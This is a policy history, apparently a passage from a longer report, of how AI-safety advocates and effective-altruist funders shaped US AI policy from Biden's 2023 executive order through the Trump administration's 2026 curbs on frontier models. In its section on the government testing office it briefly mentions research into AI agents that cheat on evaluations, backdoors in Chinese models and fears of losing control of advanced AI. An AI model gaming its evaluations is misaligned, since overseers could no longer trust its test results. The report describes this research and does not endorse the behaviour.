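By October 2023 the programme had started its second cohort. Politico found current or former fellows in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, on the House Science Committee and on the Senate Commerce Committee. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, worked on AI mainly with Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and all three had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A notice for the 2025 cohort, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, also named the White House and the Commerce Department as past hosts.

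These placements are documented, but their effect on policy is much less clear. Photographs show the fellows of Rounds and Heinrich at a closed Senate meeting on AI in September 2023, which proves they had access but not that they changed anyone's mind. Heinrich's office said that his fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's said that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI, and an aide on the Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked largely on policy related to a law subsidising chipmaking. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Offices have a reason to play down an outsider's part in their work, but some fellows did have jobs far from AI policy, including one in the health department who helped run the programme that gave Americans free COVID tests and masks.

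The best evidence of influence over a particular policy comes from Horizon's own profiles of its fellows. They described one fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls" and another at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau as studying whether such controls could reduce risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government after their fellowships. Those offers may matter more than the fellowships, because a permanent employee no longer depends on Horizon's money. Lisa Einstein, the fellow placed at CISA in 2022, became the agency's first chief AI officer in 2024.

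The programme placed fellows with both parties. The Washington Examiner counted nine in the offices of congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. That split fits Matheny's original advice better than it fits the movement's own politics.

### The October 2023 executive order

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the broadest federal policy on AI up to that point. Its fourth section, on safety and security, was closest to the AI-safety community's concerns. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

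That section required companies to tell the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests had found. A company running 29,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about 100 days to reach that threshold. No model known to the public had used that much computation. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations. Companies also had to report large computing clusters. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

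The most disputed question about the order is how much of it came from RAND. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told a RAND meeting in October 2023 that the organisation's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that he expected from the White House the following week. This is strong evidence that RAND contributed, though chief executives tend to talk up their organisation's impact when speaking to their own staff.

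Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, accusing RAND of an "outsized role" in drafting the order, especially its fourth section (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited press reports that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. RAND's spokesperson had described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. The two accounts overlap, since a recommendation can take the form of draft text, but outsiders cannot tell how much of RAND's wording ended up in the order without seeing the drafts.

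Cruz also argued that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate panel that September. The match is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when officials must already have written much of it. He had also worked in the Biden White House alongside Matheny, so he may simply have known what his former colleagues were planning.

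RAND's people also wanted a stronger policy, which was to license the developers of advanced AI. In April 2023 Alstott emailed other policy groups a detailed licensing plan, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. But Biden's order contained no licensing scheme, and Congress never passed one.

Most of the order dealt with other subjects and reflected other interests. Its civil-rights provisions built on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House had published in 2022, and directed agencies to look for discrimination by software used in housing, public benefits and criminal justice. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the blueprint, has called effective altruists' fears about AI "speculative science fiction". The Biden White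 House therefore took advice from people who strongly disagreed about which dangers mattered. The order also endorsed collective bargaining and directed the Labor Department to write principles for employers on job losses and the monitoring of workers.

The security provisions are harder to assign to one group. One required the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models, an idea that would appeal to anyone worried about China. Another promoted the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, a subject Matheny's agency had funded years earlier. The link is suggestive, but many biosecurity experts outside effective altruism also wanted screening. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), described the order's aim as protecting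 Americans' safety and privacy while keeping the country ahead in AI. Paul Scharre, the center's director of studies, called the order "a significant step forward" for AI safety in a separate CNAS response (2023). He had received an Open Philanthropy grant in 2020, so his approval is weak evidence that people outside the network were pleased.

### The AI Safety Institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. The administration put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. The order required NIST to write guidelines for testing powerful models, and the new institute took on much of that work. It could test a company's model only if the company agreed, as OpenAI and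 Anthropic did in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025.

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from Biden's economic policy staff. The Commerce Department drew more attention when it named Paul Christiano head of AI safety in April 2024. Christiano was well qualified. At OpenAI he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and became standard across the industry. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, where the testing group METR began. He also had close ties to effective altruism and had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he left to join the institute.

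In March 2024, before the department had confirmed Christiano's appointment, the technology site VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees objected to him and that some had threatened to resign. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism would damage the institute's objectivity. The report relied on anonymous sources, so the number of objectors is unknown. Their concern was understandable in an agency whose reputation depends on neutral measurement. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reproduced a social-media post saying that Christiano put the chance of "doom" at 50% once AI systems are as intelligent as people. Someone with that view might find an ambiguous test result more alarming than a colleague would. But most people who had spent years studying dangerous AI behaviour had some opinion about how likely it was.

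Christiano's job was to design and run tests of frontier models, particularly for abilities that could threaten national security. This gave a prominent member of the AI-safety community real authority inside the government. No one has shown that most of the fellows had such authority. But Christiano was one of several senior appointees. In the same announcement, the department named Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist known for criticising the power of wealthy donors, as a senior adviser.

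### Whose interests did they serve?

Critics of these arrangements objected to both the subjects the network promoted and the money behind it. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress would act on AI only once before losing interest. RAND answered that analysts could study catastrophic risks and present harms at the same time. That is true of a think tank with hundreds of researchers, but less so of a Senate office with one technology aide. Still, the breadth of Biden's order suggests that concern about catastrophe did not stop the White House from addressing the other subjects.

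The complaint about money is more serious. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy clearly had one in 2023, because its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies and that Horizon did not steer fellows to particular offices. Levine called it "misguided" to think money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees, and said Muehlhauser had no financial stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his stake into philanthropy.

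If Moskovitz keeps that promise, he has no ordinary profit motive. But Stretton's objection doesn't depend on profit, because a donor who sincerely wants a law can influence it through a fellow just as a greedy one can, and voters may reasonably object to both. Horizon's independence would be easier to believe if the organization relied less on one couple's money. It had other donors by late 2023, but Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave it $11.8 million that year. Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. When Politico asked what share of its money came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer.

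Raji also argued that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could afford to comply. Levine countered that rules for frontier models burden the richest companies and leave start-ups alone. Each is right about different competitors, since a small firm with a modest model would escape such rules, but one that wanted to catch up with OpenAI would have to pay for compliance just as it became a threat. Licensing was an odd thing for the network to ask for if it was working for Anthropic, because Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, publicly opposed it in June 2023 on the grounds that it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it.

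Cruz made the broadest accusation, that AI companies were shaping policy from inside the government, but his letter is unreliable on several of the links it cites. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He described $16 million in grants to RAND as money for AI risk, although most of it was for biosecurity. He also wrote that Matheny sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Matheny had left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Matheny was, however, still a trustee when Biden signed the order that RAND had helped inform. RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts and that he had no financial interest in Anthropic. Even so, it was a poor arrangement, because he led RAND while it was advising the White House on how to regulate the company.

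Some critics also accused the network of hiding its role. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask where the money came from. This criticism is unfair for the first cohort, because Open Philanthropy published every fellow's name and host. Alstott's licensing plan is a better example of secrecy. He asked recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet, and RAND said this was because the plan was unfinished.

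Effective altruists did not invent the practice of paying for experts to work in government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and a group called TechCongress also pay for fellows in Congress. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, describes a similar arrangement in Biden's science office. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of a senior official there while Schmidt held large investments in AI. Zwetsloot said that government should employ these experts permanently and that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Until Congress and the agencies pay for that expertise themselves, they will keep getting it from donors who have views on how to use it.

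## What was left of that influence after the change of administration in 2025?

Within weeks of Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025, the AI-safety community had lost its allies in the White House and the federal requirement that companies report on their most powerful models. The administration kept the government's AI-testing office but renamed it and narrowed its mission. In 2026 the administration began to restrict powerful models, but there is little sign that advocates persuaded it to.

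### What outlived the 2023 order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, along with 77 other orders and memoranda. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules, and mentions AI only in the title of Biden's order. But the 2024 Republican platform had already promised to revoke that order.

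The reporting requirement for large models ended at once because it was based on an executive order, which a president can revoke with a signature. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent regulation in September 2024 but never finished it. Repealing a finished regulation usually takes months, because the agency has to publish its plan and consider public comments.

Rules for the government's own use of AI fared much better. The revocation did not cancel what agencies had already done under the order, and in April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's guidance with two similar memos. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, list their uses of AI, and test any system that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. They had until April 2026 to make those systems comply,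 16 months longer than Biden had allowed. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) recast the chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", which suggests that Trump's staff wanted them to promote the technology more than police it.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025. Some came from laws, and others from orders Trump signed in his first term. The requirement to list uses of AI, for example, dates from his December 2020 order. Trump therefore had no reason to see it as Biden's, which helps explain why it survived.

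The surviving rules did little for the AI-safety community. They govern how agencies use software, for example to decide who gets a benefit, while the community mostly wanted to know what companies were building and how dangerous it was.

### Where Biden's appointees went

The White House officials who had worked on AI left with Biden, and several went to Anthropic. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* names three. Elizabeth Kelly of the AI Safety Institute joined in March 2025. Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, followed, and Ben Buchanan became an adviser.

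David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump had put in charge of AI policy, complained that Biden's AI staff had gone straight to Anthropic, according to The Daily Wire's *Are Biden Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown in Trump's War Department*. Some of the best-known advisers had done so, but other companies also hired former Biden officials. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted more than 100 former senior officials in the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. Many of the officials had worked on defence, chip subsidies or diplomacy and had no known link to effective altruism.

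The hires still hurt Anthropic in Washington. The Information reported that they had "aggravated" Trump officials who worked on AI. In June 2025 the company was close to hiring a Republican to run its government relations, but it called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. In October 2025, however, Dario Amodei cited the company's hiring of senior former Trump officials as evidence of common ground with the White House, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* later reported that another former Trump official had joined its board.

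Anthropic had an ordinary reason to hire Biden administration officials, since few other people had worked on government policy for frontier models. But Chhabra's team was involved in the company's negotiations with the Pentagon, which broke down in early 2026. His work in that administration made it easy for the company's opponents to describe a dispute over military AI as a fight with Democrats, though nobody has shown that it caused the breakdown.

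These officials may also find it hard to return to government. The Revolving Door Project, a left-wing watchdog, published its count to persuade the next Democratic administration not to appoint people from AI companies to senior posts.

### Vetting and fellowships

The clearest sign that past associations could block appointments came in April 2026. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run its AI-testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department replaced him with Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, while Burns was still being hired. The department said only that it had decided to go in another direction. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentions reports that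 officials forced Burns out because he had worked for Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration.

That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Even if it is true, it shows only that officials distrusted one company. They may not have cared what Burns believed about AI risk, since they had been willing to choose a safety researcher.

Vetting for loyalty went well beyond AI. In May 2025 the government's personnel office told agencies to ask most job applicants how they would advance the president's executive orders. The same month Trump withdrew his nomination of Jared Isaacman, a billionaire close to Elon Musk, to run NASA. Trump cited "prior associations", and news reports pointed to Isaacman's donations to Democrats. Trump nominated him again in November, and the Senate confirmed him in December. Donating to Democrats therefore did not always rule out an appointment, but most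 applicants have less chance than a billionaire of changing the president's mind.

There is less evidence that government offices stopped taking Horizon fellows. Agencies certainly had fewer openings for newcomers after Trump froze federal hiring on his first day and, in February 2025, abolished the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had brought graduates into agencies since the 1970s. But Horizon was still recruiting in 2026. Its advertisements show that it expected to find hosts, but not how many were in Trump's agencies. The White House also had no control over placements in Congress, many of which were with Republicans.

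### How the testing office survived

The AI Safety Institute looked likely to close in early 2025. The administration left it out of the American delegation to an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST, its parent agency, was preparing to dismiss nearly 500 probationary employees. The institute was barely a year old, so many of its staff were still in their probationary period. The eventual cuts at NIST were much smaller.

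In late May 2025 the administration was planning to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same duties as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Within days the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* dropped "safety" from the name and presented a "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick said that censorship and regulation had been "used under the guise of national security".

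The office's work changed less than its name. It still tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. It is also still the government's main contact for companies that want their models tested, a role Biden gave it in an October 2024 national security memorandum. Its newer duties include looking for backdoors in Chinese models and resisting foreign rules that burden American companies. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed spreading the use of AI through the American economy first among the office's five focus areas.

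The office's mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, limits its safety tests to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This covers much of what the AI-safety community wanted tested. It fits less well with the fear of losing control of an advanced AI, because the worst version of that danger can't be demonstrated before it happens. Staff have still studied related problems. The office's research blog includes work on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a standard concern of safety researchers.

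The office's weakest points have been its leadership and money. Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) quoted a Commerce official who said the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not done so by early November, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was running both the office and his own agency.

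The same month, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put the office's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It called the office "tiny" and said that staff had left. The office had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. By then it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had decided to call AI "super intelligence".

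Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the office's leaders to report informally to the White House. Supporters of the change think it could bring the office more attention and money. Critics fear that political appointees will soften its findings. The risk is greater while the results stay secret, because outside experts can't tell that a finding was changed if they never see the original.

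### Elon Musk and others with access

In November 2024 a post on the EA Forum argued that AI safety could still make progress under Trump if advocates presented it as a matter of national security and American strength. It described Musk as a particular reason for hope. He had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and supported California's SB 1047. The post also cited worries about AI among other Trump allies, including Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Tulsi Gabbard.

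Musk had more access than anyone from the AI-safety community had ever had, but he spent his months in government running the Department of Government Efficiency, a team that cut spending and staff. No federal AI-safety rule came out of his time there. He left at the end of May 2025 and fell out with Trump in public within days. He owned xAI, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was never a neutral advocate for rules on the industry. In September 2026 he supported Amodei's call to slow the development of new models, but Trump dismissed the concerns behind it, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

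Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another technology investor, shaped AI policy day to day, and both wanted light regulation. Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office in April 2025 and drafted much of the administration's AI plan, was closer to the safety community. He had opposed SB 1047 but took the possibility of catastrophe seriously, and he left that August. By June 2026 Sacks was stepping back, Krishnan was about to leave and Lutnick was gaining influence, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Advocates who had spent a year getting to know one set of officials had to start again with others, although the administration had not changed.

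### The foreign-aid cuts

Musk's largest effect on effective altruism's causes was in global health. On his first day back in office, Trump paused foreign aid for 90 days, and the State Department soon ordered most existing projects to stop. Musk's team moved into USAID, and in early February he boasted of "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". In March Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government was cancelling 83% of the agency's programmes, about 5,200 contracts. USAID closed in July.

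The State Department made exceptions for life-saving work. One covered HIV treatment under PEPFAR, the programme George W. Bush started in 2003, which supports treatment for about 20 million people. But the administration had frozen payments and sent home many of the staff who approved them, so some clinics that qualified for the exception still received no money.

Charities close to effective altruism mainly tried to replace the most valuable parts of the aid that was lost. GiveWell made emergency grants, and Founders Pledge and The Life You Can Save set up a rapid-response fund. Former USAID employees started Project Resource Optimization, which used GiveWell's reasoning to pick out the cancelled projects that would save the most lives for the money, and offered the list to donors. By autumn 2025 donors had given more than $110 million to projects on it. That was probably an unusually good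 use of money, but it was less than 1% of the roughly $12 billion a year that the United States had been spending on global health.

Congress saved much more. In July 2025 senators removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR from a package of spending cancellations Trump had requested. Lawmakers later approved about $9.4 billion for global health in 2026; the White House had asked for $3.8 billion. Effective altruists can claim only a little of the credit, because PEPFAR had Republican supporters long before the movement existed, and Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate's spending committee, had opposed the cut.

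Even money that Congress approves may not be spent. In August 2025 Trump asked to cancel $4.9 billion in other foreign aid so late in the budget year that the funds would expire before Congress had to act. The Supreme Court let him keep withholding most of it.

The aid cuts count against the idea that good evidence protects a programme. Researchers had studied PEPFAR for two decades and credited it with saving about 25 million lives, but it still lost staff, clinics and money within weeks of the change of administration. The evidence for PEPFAR was far stronger than the evidence anyone has for a policy on AI risk.

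### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 policies. Most aimed to speed up the industry by easing regulation, building data centres faster and selling American AI abroad. But the plan also included several things that safety advocates had wanted for years:

- research into how AI models work internally and how to keep them under control
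- tests of frontier models for dangers to national security, led by CAISI
- screening of synthetic DNA orders by suppliers to federally funded laboratories
- preparation for serious AI incidents
- ways to check where advanced chips end up, so that smugglers can't send them to China

Advocates probably deserve some credit for this part of the plan. They had developed many of these ideas in detail, and Ball knew their work. But the White House received more than 10,000 public comments, and officials who cared only about China or bioterrorism had their own reasons to support most of these proposals. Advocates had also asked for legal duties on AI companies, but the plan included almost none. It told agencies to consider withholding some funds from states with burdensome AI laws.

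Export controls show that a written plan guarantees little. The EA Forum post predicted that Trump would keep and extend Biden's limits on selling chips to China, because both parties supported them. The administration instead rescinded one of Biden's chip rules, according to the Washington Examiner. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the controls had previously allowed, to approved Chinese customers. The forecast relied too much on what Republicans in general believed and gave too little thought to whether Trump might trade the controls away.

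### Restrictions on frontier models in 2026

By spring 2026 the administration's hands-off policy was breaking down. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) attributed this to growing urgency over what the newest models could do. Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access to one of them, Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding ways to hack computer systems. The National Security Agency was reportedly using it even though the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

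In June the Commerce Department used export restrictions to block Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and the company took them offline. Nearly three weeks later Lutnick lifted the restrictions and said Anthropic had dealt with the government's security concerns.

Officials and journalists disagree about the motive for the restrictions. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official said they had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute and that "our hands were tied". Axios put much of the blame on personality clashes and poor communication. The Financial Express, citing the news agency UPI, linked the restrictions to the Pentagon dispute. Real worry about the models and irritation with the company may both have played a part.

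In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of security flaws across the government. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, the department's AI-testing office. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, officials were also working out the details of an executive order on AI while company executives lobbied them.

Safety advocates had asked for something that looked similar. RAND's leaders had recommended licensing in 2023, and in June 2026 the government in effect decided whether a company could offer its models. But under an ordinary licensing system, companies know the standards in advance and can appeal if they fail. Leicht, a writer on AI politics, calls the 2026 policy "a licensing regime by executive fiat" in *The Flood* and complains that officials announce orders and then delay, reverse or ignore them. The policy gave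 the public little assurance that the next dangerous model would be treated the same way, particularly if its maker was on better terms with the White House.

The administration became interested in controlling powerful models mostly because they had become good at hacking. By then it had pushed aside the office that the AI-safety community knew best. Advocates may still have helped indirectly. Without the institute that Biden created, the government would have had fewer people who knew how to test a frontier model, and companies would have been less used to allowing such tests.

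The EA Forum post was right that a shocking event could make restrictions possible. It suggested that limits on who may use powerful models might take more than four years, but the first came after 17 months. The post also expressed hope that the Defense Department would become a key ally once the danger was credible, but by the time Washington took the danger seriously, the department was in a legal fight with Anthropic.

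## Which Republicans share the concern about AI, and on what terms?

Several groups of Republicans want limits on AI: religious conservatives, child-safety advocates, populists who distrust large technology companies, and security hawks worried about China. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists asked him to require government approval of the most powerful models before release, which many in the AI-safety community had long wanted. But these Republicans mostly have their own reasons, and few want any link with effective altruism.

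Many of them first took the same side in mid-2025, when they opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Republican leaders in Congress had put into Trump's main budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

### What each group wants

The populists' main complaint is about power. During that fight, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told the Wall Street Journal, "You just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade," according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Georgia congresswoman, had voted for the bill without knowing about the ban, which she called "a violation of state rights". Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was among the first to demand that the ban be removed.

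Other Republicans wanted only to keep the states' existing powers, a position that doesn't require believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other governors wrote to congressional leaders. They supported Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, but not a measure that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens".

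Child-safety advocates want rules for products that children already use. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counsellor, opposed the ban because it would have undone a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. She still favours light regulation, but told Woolf that "we don't beta-test on our kids". In September 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine testified to Congress about their 16-year-old son, who had died by suicide. They blame OpenAI's chatbot and are suing the company. Laws that address these concerns may do nothing about a model that can help someone design a weapon.

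Some religious conservatives come closer to the AI-safety community's central fear. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders with ties to Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to him supporting AI that cures diseases but opposing "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", as Time's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reported. They wrote that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down, and asked for an advisory council and a role for people of faith. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals dub Trump AI president, call for advisory council* quoted Moore calling himself "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist".

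Joe Allen, who has covered AI for Bannon's *War Room* podcast, told Woolf that building something greater than the human mind was "among the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon". Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that urges caution, traces this objection to the belief that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Safety researchers mostly want to know whether people could control such a machine, but Allen would object even to one that was perfectly controlled.

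Security hawks want to slow China's AI companies but not American ones. In July 2025 Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, joined other former officials in urging the administration not to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, warned in September 2026 that "powerful AI chips are moving into China again", in an article listed on its *AI and Emerging Technology* page. Many safety advocates also support chip controls, so this may be the easiest policy for the two groups to agree on. But the hawks usually support controls because they believe America must win the AI race, which is also the industry's main argument against regulation at home.

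### How Humans First began

Humans First has tried hardest to turn these complaints into one movement. It now calls itself a conservative organisation, but staff of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity, set it up.

Allen began talking to the center's leaders, Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, about such a group in the summer of 2025, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Allen had already summed up his views as "Humans First". In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the organisation in California. It went public in March as a nonpartisan movement. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led its left wing, and Amy Kremer led its right.

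The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes a meeting that month in a New York church hall, where Allen represented the MAGA side. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group hostile to Trump. A month later, Humans First announced that it would work only with conservatives and that Kremer would chair it.

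Kremer had organised some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009 and later founded several groups that supported Trump. She helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Staff of the Center for AI Safety had asked Steinhauser and others to suggest a leader for the conservative half of Humans First, and he recommended Kremer. "She's a woman of action, she inspires others to take action," he told Transformer.

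Kremer said the nonpartisan version failed because "the left and the right operate in completely different ways". Allen, who wanted the group to stay nonpartisan, left. In March, Jordan Schachtel's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in his conservative newsletter The Dossier, had called the group a front for effective altruists who wanted to censor AI. When Kremer became chair, The Dossier called her "window dressing". In Transformer's view, such attacks played a significant part in the move away from nonpartisanship. Kremer's explanation may also be sincere, since a conservative organiser cannot do her job if her followers distrust her partners.

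### Who paid for it

The Washington Examiner traced Humans First's early funding to Open Philanthropy. It probably meant Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for AI Safety, because Open Philanthropy had changed its name to Coefficient Giving before Humans First existed. Those grants totaled more than $10.5 million by early 2024, and the center later lent Humans First its start-up money.

Kremer told the Examiner that Dustin Moskovitz had not funded the center for several years and that Humans First was separate from it by the time she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said. That may be literally true, but Humans First still owed the center the loan months later. Kremer would not tell Transformer how large the loan was, and the group did not answer when asked whether it had other funders. Moskovitz's money helped build the center, which launched Humans First, but nobody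 has shown that he chose to support the group or even knew about it.

### The letter to Trump

In mid-May 2026 Humans First sent Trump the letter from his allies. Axios published it on May 18 in *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). The signatories wrote that the most powerful systems could soon help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate markets. They compared the danger with that of nuclear power and aviation, and asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" before companies release such models.

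The letter's boldest proposal was government approval of AI systems, because it would let the government block a product. Even the administration officials who favoured testing had backed away from approval. Bannon told Axios that the letter "takes us next level". About three dozen of the signatories were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

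Some of the others came from the AI-safety community. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* names Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, who had spent years as an aide to the Republican senator John Thune. On June 3 the institute itself made nearly the same demand. In *FLI president on White House executive order* (2026), its president asked for a mandatory review that could stop the release of models posing an unacceptable risk to national security.

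Trump did not grant the letter's request. On May 21 he dropped plans to sign an order with only voluntary controls, and NDTV's *MAGA Divided Over AI As Trump Pushes For Rapid Expansion* reported that people blamed his allies in Silicon Valley. He soon signed a voluntary order that, according to CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor*, asked companies to give the government access to frontier models 30 days before release. The Commerce Department then used export controls against Anthropic's models within ten days, but there is no sign that the letter caused this.

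The letter showed that people whose loyalty to Trump was hard to question could ask for strict rules. Some officials may have been receptive. The Institute for Family Studies' *Could MAGA turn Trump against AI* cited reports that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were pressing for guardrails. But in August, Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) quoted a source who said nobody in Kremer's own group, Humans First, had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all".

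### The data-centre protests

Humans First then turned to data centres, which have angered many rural communities by using large amounts of water and electricity while creating few jobs. Trump won 69% of the rural vote in 2024, so this anger is strong in places his party depends on. In Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026), Kremer likened the gap between elites and the Republican base to the one that produced the Tea Party.

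The group announced at least 13 rallies for July 18 and later claimed 142 protests in 42 states. Schmad (2026) reported for Fox News, in *The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion*, that Green Party figures and activists aligned with Democrats had helped run the protests. Footage of five protests billed as "huge" showed sparse crowds, according to Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026). Chris Barron, the group's spokesperson and a Trump campaign surrogate in 2016, replied that MAGA had grown by turning other people into Republican voters.

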